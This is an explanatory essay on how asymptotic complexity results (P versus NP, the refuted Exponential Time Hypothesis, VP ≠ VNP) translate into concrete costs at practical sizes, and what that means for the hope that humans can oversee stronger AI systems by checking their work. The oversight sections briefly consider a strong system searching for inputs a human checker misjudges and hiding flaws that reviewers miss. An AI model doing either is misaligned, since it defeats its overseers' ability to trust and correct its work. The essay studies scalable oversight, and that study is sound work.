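# Concrete verification costs and asymptotic complexity separations

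## What does it mean that checking is easier than finding?

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, and how these requirements grow as the problems get longer. One of its central distinctions is between solving a problem and checking a solution that someone else supplies. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, there are numbers of about 400 digits that nobody is likely to factor with any combination of present computers and methods. But a laptop can multiply two proposed factors and compare the result with the original number in far less than a second.

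AI safety researchers have borrowed this distinction. If checking is much easier than finding, then perhaps people can check the work of AI systems that outperform them, and so oversee those systems. The theorems behind this hope describe how the computation required grows with input length, but a human checker has limited time, makes mistakes, and is checking one piece of work of a particular length. We need exact definitions to work out how the theorems apply to that person.

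### Problems, lengths and running times

A *decision problem* is a yes-or-no question asked of each input in an infinite family. "Is this number prime?" is a decision problem, and "Is 91 prime?" is one instance of it. Theorists assign difficulty to the whole problem, never to a single instance.

The *input length*, written n, is the number of symbols needed to write an instance down. For a number, this is its count of digits, not its size. For example, 60 binary digits can write a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Trial division looks for a factor by testing smaller numbers one after another. In its simplest form, the work is proportional to the number itself, so each extra binary digit doubles the work. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit, so an extra digit adds only a little work.

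An algorithm's running time t(n) is the number of basic steps it takes on the worst input of length n. Theorists compare running times with *big-O notation*. A running time t(n) is O(g(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that t(n) < c·g(n) for every n ≥ n₀. The comparison therefore ignores constant factors and inputs shorter than n₀. For example, a running time of 1,000n² is O(n²), but n³/1,000 is not, even though it is smaller than n² for every n below 1,000.

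An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n⁵. P is the class of decision problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. In 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds each proposed polynomial time as the formal counterpart of "solvable in practice", and most theorists have used it that way since.

### Certificates and NP

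The subset-sum problem asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. For the list 14, 23, 31, 47, 58 and the target 92, the answer is yes, and anyone can confirm it by adding 14, 31 and 47. Extra information that makes an answer quick to check, like these three numbers, is called a *certificate*. If the target is 93, the answer is no, and there is no equally convenient proof. The obvious way to be sure is to check all 32 subsets of the list.

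NP is the class of decision problems whose yes-instances have short certificates that are quick to check. More precisely, a problem is in NP if there are a polynomial p and a polynomial-time test R such that x is a yes-instance exactly when some string y (the certificate), of length at most p(|x|), passes the test R(x, y). The letters stand for "non-deterministic polynomial time", after an equivalent definition that uses machines with several possible next steps. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the test can solve the instance without using the certificate.

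The definition of NP does not require no-instances to have short certificates, and most theorists believe that for subset sum and many other NP problems such certificates do not always exist. The claim that a long program has no bugs is like the answer for 93. It covers every case, so a single example can refute it but not prove it.

### Sixty numbers

A larger version of the puzzle might have 60 numbers of 18 digits each. The numbers need to be long because a puzzle with short ones can be solved quickly with a table of possible totals. Checking a proposed subset takes at most 59 additions and one comparison with the target. Without a proposed subset, one option is brute force, which means trying the subsets one by one, and there are 2⁶⁰ of them, about 10¹⁸.

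Brute force overstates how hard finding is, because better algorithms exist. In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni published one now known as meet-in-the-middle, which *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) covers in its discussion of subset sum. The algorithm splits the 60 numbers into two halves of 30 and lists the total of every subset of each half, which gives two lists of 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion each. It sorts one list and then, for each total in the other, searches the sorted list for the amount that would bring the sum to the target. The work grows roughly as 2 to the power n/2, where n is the count of numbers, so 60 numbers take a few tens of billions of steps instead of a search through about 10¹⁸ subsets.

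Improving on that took almost half a century. In *Subset Sum in Time $2^{n/2}/\text{poly}(n)$*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023) gave what they believed was the first faster algorithm for worst-case inputs in the standard models of computer memory. It is faster by a factor slightly larger than the square root of n. In October 2026, *Subset Sum via Partial Match* lowered the exponent from 0.5n to about 0.499998n, which settled a longstanding open question for theorists. For 60 numbers, the smaller exponent alone reduces the running time by about a hundredth of one percent.

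Subset sum is *NP-complete*, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm. The conjecture that none exists, P ≠ NP, formalizes the intuition that finding can be harder than checking. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put its probability at 96% in late November, the day after Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of its algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP.

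Aaronson had earlier lowered his estimate from 97% to 95% because of a surprise in the other direction. Many theorists had assumed a stronger statement, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the NP-complete problem 3-SAT needs a number of steps exponential in its number of variables, n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The algorithm is still far from polynomial time, but NP-completeness is no longer a reason to expect that a problem needs fully exponential time.

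### The verifier as a machine

A *verifier* is the person or machine that decides whether a proposed answer is correct. In the theory, it is always a machine that follows its rule exactly. It takes an instance x and a proposed certificate w, runs for a polynomial number of steps, and accepts or rejects. If x is a yes-instance, at least one certificate makes it accept. If x is a no-instance, no certificate does. This second guarantee holds whatever the ability or motives of the certificate's supplier, which makes the theory attractive to anyone who has to deal with a strong and untrusted supplier of answers. The *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong outputs that a checker approves, is zero by definition in the theory.

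A randomised verifier makes random choices and may err, but its designer can calculate a bound on the probability of error. Suppose somebody claims that C is the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a faster test. The verifier draws a random list r of a thousand 0s and 1s, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. That takes about three million multiplications. The two sides always agree if C is correct, and they disagree at least half the time if any entry of C is wrong. Twenty runs with independently drawn lists therefore accept a wrong C less than once in a million times, using about 60 million multiplications in all.

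The general definition allows errors in both directions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, state the usual thresholds: for a yes-instance, some certificate makes the verifier accept with probability above 2/3, and for a no-instance, the verifier accepts with probability below 1/3 whatever the certificate. Because the verifier uses fresh random coins on each run, it can reduce its error rate by running many times and taking the majority verdict. About 250 runs are enough to push the chance of a wrong verdict below one in a million. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which repeated human checks may not be, since a person rereading a document may well miss an error for the same reason they missed it the first time.

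### From complexity to oversight

The informal argument for applying this to AI is roughly that judging an answer takes less ability and effort than producing one, so a judge of modest ability can tell good answers from bad ones even when a much stronger system produced them. By this reasoning, people can train and supervise systems that outperform them by rewarding or accepting only the answers that pass their checks.

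*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an early statement of the idea that checking is easier than finding. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and a system can learn these by imitation. Other tasks are beyond any human demonstrator, such as making a robot do a backflip when its controls do not correspond to human movement, but a person can still recognise a good performance. The paper likens the demonstrable tasks to P and the recognisable ones to NP.

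In "AI safety via debate", Irving, Christiano and Amodei model the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm H. H can solve problems in P unaided, and it can handle problems in NP if a system of unlimited power proposes an answer x to the question q and H only has to judge the pair (q, x). Because a person may be unable to judge an answer even with an explanation, they propose having two AI systems argue in front of the judge. In the formal model, this extends the judge's reach well beyond NP. They assume throughout that "judging debates is easier than debating", and they describe the complexity results as "analogies only", leaving it to experiments to show how human judges perform.

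Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrate the difference between checking and finding with the board game Go. No human player can tell the program AlphaZero which move to make next, yet it reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, because it is easy to work out who has won a finished game. In slides on the same work, they summarize their motivation: "It is easier to verify a solution than to find one."

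Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point out a limit that the Go example doesn't show. The classical theorems about efficient checking apply to tasks with exact mathematical definitions, and drafting a good contract has no such definition. It can only be checked by human judgement, which they model as a black box that the verifier may consult. Each consultation is a *query*. In this setting, NP becomes the class of problems whose solutions can be verified with a polynomial number of human judgements. That number can still be large. For a contract of 1,000 clauses, n² judgements would be a million, which is part of the reason they look for protocols in which the number of queries stays fixed as the task grows.

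### Growth, one size, one person

Someone who says that something is easier to check than to find may be answering any of three questions, and the answers can differ for the same problem.

P versus NP and most results in complexity theory concern how costs grow as inputs get longer. An *asymptotic separation* is a theorem or conjecture that one cost eventually outgrows another. For subset sum, the number of additions needed to check a proposed answer grows in proportion to n, while the cost of finding an answer grows exponentially in n for every algorithm in this section. People disagree about how long inputs must be before such a statement is useful.

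The *concrete cost* of a computation is the actual number of steps, hours or dollars it takes at one stated size. At a billion steps a second, a computer takes about 36 years to try all the subsets of 60 numbers, about a minute to run the meet-in-the-middle algorithm, and some 60 nanoseconds to add up a proposed answer. The *checking ratio*, the time needed to produce a piece of work divided by the time needed to check it, is about 2 × 10¹⁶ with brute force and about 10⁹ with meet-in-the-middle. The ratio fell by a factor of nearly 20 million, for the same problem at the same size, because someone found a better algorithm in 1974.

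The effort a person spends checking an answer is naturally measured in *person-hours*, each being one hour of one person's work. Adding 60 numbers of 18 digits by hand means handling 1,080 digits, which takes 18 minutes at one digit a second, and a single mistake makes the total wrong. The computer running meet-in-the-middle finds the answer in about a minute, so at this size checking on paper takes a person about 18 times as long as finding takes the machine. On larger problems, finding becomes the slower job. With 100 numbers of 30 digits, the same algorithm needs more than three years at the same speed, and memory for two lists of 10¹⁵ entries, while a person can check the answer on paper in about 50 minutes.

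## Do asymptotic separations say anything about problems of practical size?

The subset-sum figures for 60 and 100 numbers are counts of the steps that particular algorithms take. These counts don't rely on P ≠ NP, and a proof of the conjecture wouldn't change them, because of the order of the quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") in its full statement.

### The quantifiers of P ≠ NP

An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions on true/false variables, such as "x₁ is true or x₅ is false or x₈ is true". The question is whether some assignment of values meets all the conditions at once. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, P ≠ NP is equivalent to this statement:

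*For every algorithm A that solves 3-SAT, every constant c and every exponent k, there is an instance x on which A takes more than c·|x|ᵏ steps.*

Here |x| is the length of x. The hard instance comes last in the sentence, so it may depend on A, c and k, and nothing limits its length. If c is 10¹⁰⁰, the shortest hard instance may have more symbols than anyone could write down. Each algorithm must have infinitely many hard instances, because a larger c would cover any finite list of exceptions. But the gaps between their lengths can be enormous.

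P ≠ NP does not imply that 3-SAT is slow to solve at any particular input length. For a given length N, only finitely many instances have N symbols or fewer, so a programmer could in principle store all their answers in a branching table and find the right one by reading the instance symbol by symbol, in about N steps. If the program uses brute force on longer instances, it solves 3-SAT correctly and is fast on every instance up to length N. Such a program exists for every N, even if P ≠ NP.

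Nobody could build a lookup table of answers for every instance of up to 1,000 binary symbols, because it would need about 10³⁰¹ entries and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. But running time counts steps and ignores the size of the program. Theorists who want to account for size use circuits, with a separate circuit for each input length, and count the gates. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) illustrates the idea with a 32-bit adder. We learn nothing from its failure to add 40-bit numbers. Most theorists also believe that NP-complete problems have no circuits of polynomial size, which is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. But a polynomial can have any constant and any exponent, so this conjecture doesn't determine how many gates are needed at a given input length, just as P ≠ NP doesn't determine the number of steps.

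### When the exponential algorithm is faster

Suppose a linear algorithm takes 10¹⁰⁰·n steps, and an exponential algorithm for the same problem takes 2^(n/10⁶) steps on top of reading the input. At n = 1,000, the linear algorithm needs 10¹⁰³ steps, while the exponential one needs about one step beyond reading the input. The linear algorithm could not process even one symbol in the lifetime of the universe, yet it is the efficient one by the usual asymptotic standard.

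The exponential algorithm stays usable up to an input length of about 60 million, where it takes about 2⁶⁰ steps, or 36 years at a billion steps a second. The linear algorithm becomes faster only at a length of about 361 million, where both need more than 10¹⁰⁸ steps.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, makes the same point with running times of 1.00000001ⁿ and n^10,000, and grants that the exponential one would be much faster in practice. It stays faster until n is about 31 trillion. Aaronson defends the usual reading on the empirical ground that algorithms like these rarely turn up.

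### Galactic algorithms

Computer scientists call an algorithm *galactic* if it outperforms the alternatives only on inputs far larger than any that will ever occur. The 3-SAT algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 are a clear example.

Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's version as 2^O(n·log log n/√log n), apart from a polynomial factor, where n is the number of variables. Brute force takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the new algorithm multiplies the exponent by log log n/√log n, which shrinks towards zero very slowly. If logarithms are to base 2 and the constant hidden in the big-O is 1, this factor is still about 0.97 at a million variables, and the algorithm beats brute force only above 65,536 variables. If the hidden constant is 10, the crossover moves to about 10^6,200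 variables.

Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster than brute force only above 10^10,000 variables, according to Anthropic's own analysis as reported in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026). Nobody could write down a formula of that size. The crossover with the better exponential-time algorithms that already exist for 3-SAT would be at an even larger size.

So theorists had to give up a hypothesis that many of their results relied on, even though the amount of computation needed at any usable size did not change. By contrast, the 1974 meet-in-the-middle algorithm greatly reduced the computation needed to solve subset sum on 60 numbers, but theorists still believed that the problem takes exponential time.

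Even among NP-complete problems, a fast algorithm for one may do little for another. Fortnow points out that the October result gives nothing new for subset sum or the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. If a problem with n items becomes a formula with n² variables, an algorithm that takes slightly fewer than 2^(n²) steps on the formula is far slower than trying 2ⁿ possibilities directly. NP-complete problems are equivalent only up to a polynomial change in length, and at practical sizes that change can be the most important factor.

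### Polynomial time as a stand-in for "feasible"

The *Cobham–Edmonds thesis* identifies feasible computation with polynomial time. Ladha and colleagues treat it as an *explication*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one. The thesis can't be proved in the ordinary sense because "feasible" has no prior mathematical definition, so we can only judge how well polynomial time works as a replacement.

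An obvious objection is that a polynomial-time problem can have a huge exponent. By the time hierarchy theorem, for every k, even 10,000, P contains problems that no algorithm solves in fewer than about nᵏ steps. Ladha and colleagues reply that theorists built these problems to be hard, and that nobody wants them solved for any other reason. Problems of independent interest tend to have much smaller exponents, which later work has lowered. For linear programming (maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints), the first polynomial-time method took on the order of n⁴·L steps, where L is the number of bits needed to write the problem down, and was too slow for practical use. Narendra Karmarkar reduced this to n^3.5·L in 1984, and the exponent is now about 2.38. The first polynomial bound for factoring polynomials with integer coefficients was about n⁸, and today's is about n³.

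Ladha and colleagues call this regularity a social phenomenon and say their argument is empirical. The regularity may partly reflect which problems researchers choose and which algorithms they publish. In 2011, Aaronson listed the rarity of n^10,000 algorithms among the facts that complexity theory relies on but cannot yet explain.

Another argument for using P is that it is the same for every reasonable model of computation. By contrast, the class of problems solvable in linear time depends on the machine. A Turing machine with two tapes can decide whether a word is a palindrome in time proportional to its length, while a machine with one tape needs time proportional to the square of the length. P is also closed under composition, so a polynomial-time program that calls a polynomial-time subroutine at every step still runs in polynomial time.

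These are good reasons to build a theory on P, but they make P a poor guide to concrete cost. According to Ladha and colleagues, a multi-tape Turing machine can simulate T steps of a random-access machine, the model closest to a real computer, in O(T³) steps. A program that takes one second at a billion steps a second could take about 32 billion years on a Turing machine running at the same speed. P stays the same across these machines because its definition ignores polynomial slowdowns like this one.

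In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson quotes, Kurt Gödel asked an early version of the P versus NP question that specified small exponents. He considered a machine that finds a proof of length n, if one exists, in K·n or K·n² steps, and wrote that it could replace the mathematician's effort on yes-or-no questions. The modern question allows any fixed exponent, which makes the theory cleaner but drops the requirement that mattered for the mathematician, that the exponent be small.

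Feasibility also depends on who is computing. Ladha and colleagues mention property testing, a field whose specialists treat even reading the whole input as infeasible. For a person responsible for a million lines of code, reading all of it is similarly impractical.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Running time means the time on the worst input of each length, so P ≠ NP would be true even if only a few unusual inputs of each length were hard. Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the October refutation also concerned worst-case time.

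SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment, can perform far better on typical formulas than on the worst cases. Engineers use them every day, for example to check chip designs, and they often settle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, far too many for brute force. Yet they can fail on some small formulas. One encodes the obviously false claim that 20 pigeons can sit in 19 holes with no two sharing, and needs only 380 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that *resolution*, the kind of reasoning standard solvers are based on, needs exponentially long refutations for formulas of this kind. A solver without a special method for counting soon runs out of time as the number of pigeons grows.

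The number of variables is a poor predictor of how long a solver will take. Some structure in the formulas that engineers write helps solvers, but researchers find it hard to say exactly what that structure is. Aaronson makes a similar remark about "the types of instances that normally arise in practice".

Linear programming also shows a gap between asymptotic and practical performance. The simplex method, introduced in 1947, takes exponential time in the worst case, yet industry has relied on it for decades. The later ellipsoid method runs in polynomial time but never replaced it.

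Almost all theorists believe that some NP problems are hard on average for a suitable distribution of inputs, and modern cryptography depends on this being true. For a few problems, such as computing discrete logarithms, they have proved that random inputs are as hard as the worst ones. Whether this holds for any NP-complete problem was a major open question when Aaronson wrote. P ≠ NP could be true even if nearly every instance that arises in practice is easy.

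### VP ≠ VNP and its bound

Until November 2026, the best-known separations between easy and hard problems in this area were conjectures. Anthropic then released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, so there is now a theorem with a bound that one can evaluate at particular problem sizes.

The theorem concerns the *permanent* of an n × n matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row without using any column twice gives a product of n entries, and the permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half of the products. Gil's *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (2026) works through the 3 × 3 matrix with entries 1 to 9, which has determinant 0 and permanent 450. The signs allow cancellations that make the determinant quick to compute.

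Roughly, VP contains the families of polynomials that circuits can compute with polynomially many additions and multiplications. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. Leslie Valiant showed that the permanent is one of the hardest members of VNP, so VP ≠ VNP means that no polynomial-size circuits compute it.

In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow reports the result from Anthropic's paper that the circuits need size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)). The Ω hides a constant c in the exponent, and the bound holds only for n above some unspecified threshold. The bound can be rewritten as n^(c·(log n)^(1/3)). This power of n grows slowly but without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial. With base-2 logarithms and c = 1, the power is about 2.2 at n = 1,000 and 3.1 at n = 1 billion.

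The bound overtakes nᵏ when log₂ n exceeds (k/c)³. The table gives the matrix size at which this happens for two illustrative values of c.

| The bound exceeds | if c = 1, from n of about | if c = 1/2, from n of about |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 256 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| n³ | 134 million | 10⁶⁵ |
| n⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁵⁴ |

An n × n matrix has n² entries, and a circuit has to use all of them, so the theorem's lower bound adds nothing until it exceeds n². Once the bound exceeds n³, computing the permanent provably takes more operations than computing a determinant by schoolbook elimination. For c = 1, the bound passes n³ at matrices with 134 million rows.

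For a thousand-row matrix, the theorem with c = 1 would guarantee that computing the permanent takes at least about 2.9 million operations, which a computer performs in a few thousandths of a second. The best known method would take about 10³⁰¹ operations, because its work roughly doubles with each extra row. People who say that the permanent of such a matrix is out of reach are still relying, as they were before November, on nobody having found a better method.

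The theorem doesn't settle P versus NP, because it covers only circuits that add and multiply, and an ordinary computer can also manipulate the individual bits of numbers. Gil points out that if P = NP, some method that manipulates bits must compute permanents faster than any arithmetic does. Fortnow adds that even the direct Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP doesn't follow from the theorem, and describes a resolution of P versus NP as "far out of reach for man or machine". The permanent is also closer to counting solutions than to finding one, so the theorem bears only indirectly on the gap between finding and checking.

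### From complexity to oversight, premise by premise

The hope that people can oversee stronger AI systems because checking is easier than finding rests on more than one premise. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

- P ≠ NP.
- The gap between finding and checking is already wide at the sizes people deal with.
- It is wide for the cases that actually come up.
- The work people want from AI systems is of a kind that can be checked.
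- A person can carry out the check.
- Therefore people can oversee systems that outperform them, by accepting only the work that passes.

**P ≠ NP** is very probably true, but the argument hardly depends on it. An overseer needs an upper limit on the computation required to check a solution, and P ≠ NP gives a lower limit on the computation required to find one. If somebody published a practical algorithm for subset sum, checking a proposed subset would take as little computation as before. Checking is easy by the definition of NP, without any conjecture. Aaronson asks in general whether the conclusions people draw from P ≠ NP depend on it or whether easier statements would support them, and here an easier statement is enough.

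An asymptotic statement cannot establish a gap at practical sizes. That requires either operation counts for the best known algorithms or bounds with explicit numbers, and cryptographers have worked out some such bounds.

Aaronson concedes the logical point but doesn't conclude that complexity theory is irrelevant. A sceptic who rejects the best available theory ought to say which part fails. Someone who doubts that quantum computers will ever be useful, for example, can point to the physics, to the existence of fast classical algorithms, or to overheads that outweigh the benefit. Each of these is a specific claim that could turn out to be wrong. Likewise, someone who relies on the gap ought to say at what input length and against which algorithm it holds.

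Even if finding a solution is hard in the worst case, typical instances may be easy. Worst-case analysis is more useful for checking, because an NP verifier's guarantees hold for every input, including those an adversary picks. A person checking answers has no similar guarantee, and a strong system could search for an input that this person misjudges.

The premise that work can be checked has drawn the most direct criticism. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one comes from thinking about NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify. P ≠ NP therefore implies only that checking is easier than finding for some problems where checking is easy.

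Wentworth gives an example where checking is harder than producing. It is trivial to write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

Several replies challenge the comparison. One notes that P and NP classify problems and leave the choice of proof system open. For a fixed problem, a verifier can always ignore the certificate and run the producer's procedure, so checking never has to take more computation than finding a solution. This holds only if the verifier has the resources to run that procedure, and an overseer weaker than the AI system usually doesn't.

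Other commenters object that the producer in the halting example supplies a program with no argument that it halts. An overseer could also demand a proof and reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow. Similarly, anyone can multiply two 200-digit primes, but a checker who sees only the product has to factor it. If the producer also supplies both factors, one multiplication confirms the factorization, so checking was harder than producing in this example only because the producer withheld the primes.

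The longest exchange begins with a commenter arguing from everyday experience that it is easier to review a paper than to write one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The commenter adds that borderline cases don't matter much because the person who delegates can refuse them. For example, someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches can ask for a taller one.

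Wentworth answers that the difficulty comes from having to be right about every possible input when an adversary may choose them. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it because reviewers needn't catch every problem, and people tend to delegate tasks whose results are easy to check, so everyday experience is a biased sample of tasks. The commenter accepts that certifying arbitrary software as secure is much harder than writing secure software. But once someone points out a specific flaw, confirming it is usually easy, so one AI system can look for flaws in another's work while a person judges its reports. Alignment researcher Jan Leike describes the same division of labour in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where a language model points out possible bugs and a person decides whether they are real.

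This helps with the claim "there is a bug here". A third participant worries about the claim "there are no bugs", because repeatedly fixing whatever the critic reports never gives a reason to believe that the last flaw is gone. An example in the AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* blurs the two claims. In the example, building the code behind a site like Instagram takes a team years, but checking that the site works properly is quick. That is true if "works" means that the pages load and the buttons respond. If it also means that no attacker can read private messages, nobody can check it by clicking around.

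Wentworth seems right that P ≠ NP doesn't show that any given task is checkable. The best replies propose, in effect, that the overseer accept work only if the producer supplies something checkable. Engineers already do this. For example, many websites let users write in a restricted format such as Markdown instead of raw HTML, because it is hard to tell whether a piece of HTML is harmless. The rule can keep the false acceptance rate low, but it also rejects good work that lacks a short certificate, and how much would be lost depends on the task.

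The two sides also disagree about how often a capable producer can hide a flaw that people fail to recognise even after someone points it out. Wentworth mentions unreliable juries as indirect evidence that this happens. The commenter looked at entries from a contest for deceptive C programs and found that laypeople could recognise the trick quickly once they had been shown it, but one contest is thin evidence about systems stronger than its entrants. The commenter also suggests settling the matter by looking for flaws that take an hour to recognise, then ten hours, then a hundred, and seeing how many there are, which is more useful than either example.

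In complexity theory, a verifier may take any polynomial number of steps, so a quadratic check counts as efficient even when it would take a person too long to carry out. If a program has 10,000 functions, a reviewer who wants to confirm that no two of them interfere must check about 50 million pairs. At one minute per pair, this takes about 833,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work. A computer that needs a millisecond per pair would finish in about 14 hours.

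## Where has the gap been calculated for actual sizes?

By the end of 1973, theorists had proved exponential lower bounds for several problems, but nobody had worked out the input length at which any of those bounds took effect. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer then did this for one problem. The result appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 PhD thesis, and the two published the proof in a journal in 2002 as *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*.

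### A lower bound at 610 symbols

The problem is to decide whether sentences in a logic called WS1S (the weak monadic second-order theory of one successor) are true. These sentences are about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and finite sets of them. An example is "every nonempty finite set has a largest member." Algorithms that can decide every such sentence have existed since about 1960.

Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that any circuit that decides all sentences of up to 610 symbols has more than 10¹²⁵ two-input gates. They estimated that the known universe could hold at most 10¹²⁵ tightly packed protons. They counted gates because step counts are meaningless for a finite set of inputs, whose answers can all be stored in a lookup table. They derived the gate bound from a counting argument and an encoding.

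A counting argument shows that at least one function from 430 bits to one bit has no circuit of 2^420 NAND gates. A NAND gate returns 0 only when both its inputs are 1, and circuits with enough of these gates can compute any function. There are 2^(2^430) functions from 430 bits to one bit. A circuit is determined by where each gate's two inputs come from, so there are at most about 2^(840·2^420) circuits of this size, or roughly 2^(2^429.7), which is fewer than the number of functions. With 429 input bits, the argument would fail.

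Stockmeyer and Meyer then pick one hard function, f. They represent each function by its column of 2⁴³⁰ outputs, sort the columns alphabetically, and take the first function that has no circuit of 2⁴²⁰ NAND gates. This description identifies f completely, although nobody could write f out. They compare the step to the Berry paradox, in which the phrase "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables" names that integer in eighteen syllables.

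For any 430-bit input x, the encoding produces a WS1S sentence that is true exactly when f(x) = 1. It means roughly that there is a set F such that F contains the number standing for x, no circuit of 2⁴²⁰ gates computes F, and every set that comes before F can be computed by some circuit of that size. The formula for "some circuit of that size computes F" takes 397 symbols, and the sentence uses it twice. Rewriting the sentence so that one copy serves both uses shortens it from 966 symbols to 610.

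A circuit that translates x into its sentence needs at most about 2 × 10¹¹ gates. Connecting it to a circuit that decides 610-symbol sentences gives a circuit for f. If the deciding circuit had 2⁴¹⁷ gates or fewer, the combined circuit would be too small to compute f, even after allowing for gates more powerful than NAND. So the deciding circuit must have more than 2⁴¹⁷ gates, which is more than 10¹²⁵.

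The conditions of the general theorem first hold at 482 symbols, where the bound is about four billion gates. From there, each extra symbol multiplies the bound by roughly ten. According to a comment under *P=NP* (2017), a post on a complexity theory blog, 564 symbols are enough to require more gates than the observable universe has atoms, assuming 10⁸⁰ atoms. Stockmeyer and Meyer show that at 614 symbols, a circuit that uses random bits and is right with probability at least 2/3 still needs 10¹²⁵ gates.

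Stockmeyer and Meyer knew of no other worked example of this kind in 2002. The method works because short WS1S sentences can describe enormous circuits, which short instances of NP-complete problems don't seem able to do. The best lower bounds then known for unrestricted circuits solving problems in NP were about three gates per input bit. For a 3,660-bit input, the length of a 610-symbol WS1S sentence, that would come to about 11,000 gates.

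The theorem is also about deciding sentences, and it gives almost no information about checking certificates for them. Suppose every true 610-symbol sentence had a b-bit certificate that a circuit of a billion gates could check. Then 2ᵇ copies of that circuit, one for each possible certificate, would decide any 610-symbol sentence. The theorem therefore forces b to be at least about 387 bits, which is less than 50 bytes. Like P ≠ NP, the theorem concerns the hardest cases, and researchers have used the program MONA since the 1990s to decide many WS1S sentences that come up in practice.

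### Concrete security

Cryptographers need to know how secure a scheme is at a particular key length. Under the traditional definition, a scheme is secure if every polynomial-time attacker's chance of success becomes negligible as keys get longer. This doesn't determine whether a 2,048-bit key is long enough. In the 1990s Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, with several co-authors, developed an alternative called *concrete security*. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker who runs for at most t steps succeeds with probability above ε, where t and ε are specific numbers. The definition can also limit other resources, such as how many signed messages the attacker sees.

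A digital signature is a kind of certificate that lets anyone with the signer's public key check in a fraction of a millisecond that a message came from the signer. If the scheme is (t, ε)-secure, a forger with t steps has at most an ε chance of getting a false signature accepted.

In *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures* (1996), Bellare and Rogaway analysed a simple RSA scheme in which the signer applies a hash function, which scrambles a message of any length into a string of fixed length, and then signs the result. They proved that a forger who computes q hashes succeeds with probability at most about q times the probability of inverting RSA (undoing its encryption without the private key) in about the same time. If the forger computes 2⁶⁰ hashes, and inverting RSA in that time succeeds with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁰, the forger's chance is at most about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million.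 For their improved scheme, PSS, the proven bound stays near 2⁻⁸⁰.

Both schemes meet the traditional definition, which ignores the difference between the two bounds. In the concrete version, the simple scheme needs a longer key to reach the 2⁻⁸⁰ guarantee. The bound of one in a million limits only what the proof guarantees, and nobody had an attack that succeeded that often. In 2000 Jean-Sébastien Coron improved the guarantee with a better proof, without changing the scheme.

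These guarantees depend on treating the hash function as perfectly random and on assuming that inverting RSA takes a certain amount of computation. No one has proved that amount, so cryptographers estimate it from attempts to break RSA, mainly by factoring.

### Factoring records

An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can break the key. In 2020, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number from a list of such numbers that the company RSA published as a challenge in 1991. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, puts the total at about 2,700 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. The computation used tens of thousands of machines and took a few months.

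The team used the number field sieve, the best published method for numbers of this size. The first stage, sieving, took 2,450 core-years to collect a huge number of algebraic relations. The second stage took the other 250 core-years to combine the relations into a factorization by solving a very large system of linear equations.

A computer checks the result by multiplying the two 125-digit factors and comparing the product with RSA-250. This takes 49 multiplications of 64-bit words and some additions, or about 50 nanoseconds on one of the cores that did the factoring. Factoring RSA-250 therefore took about 2 × 10¹⁸ times as much core time as checking the result.

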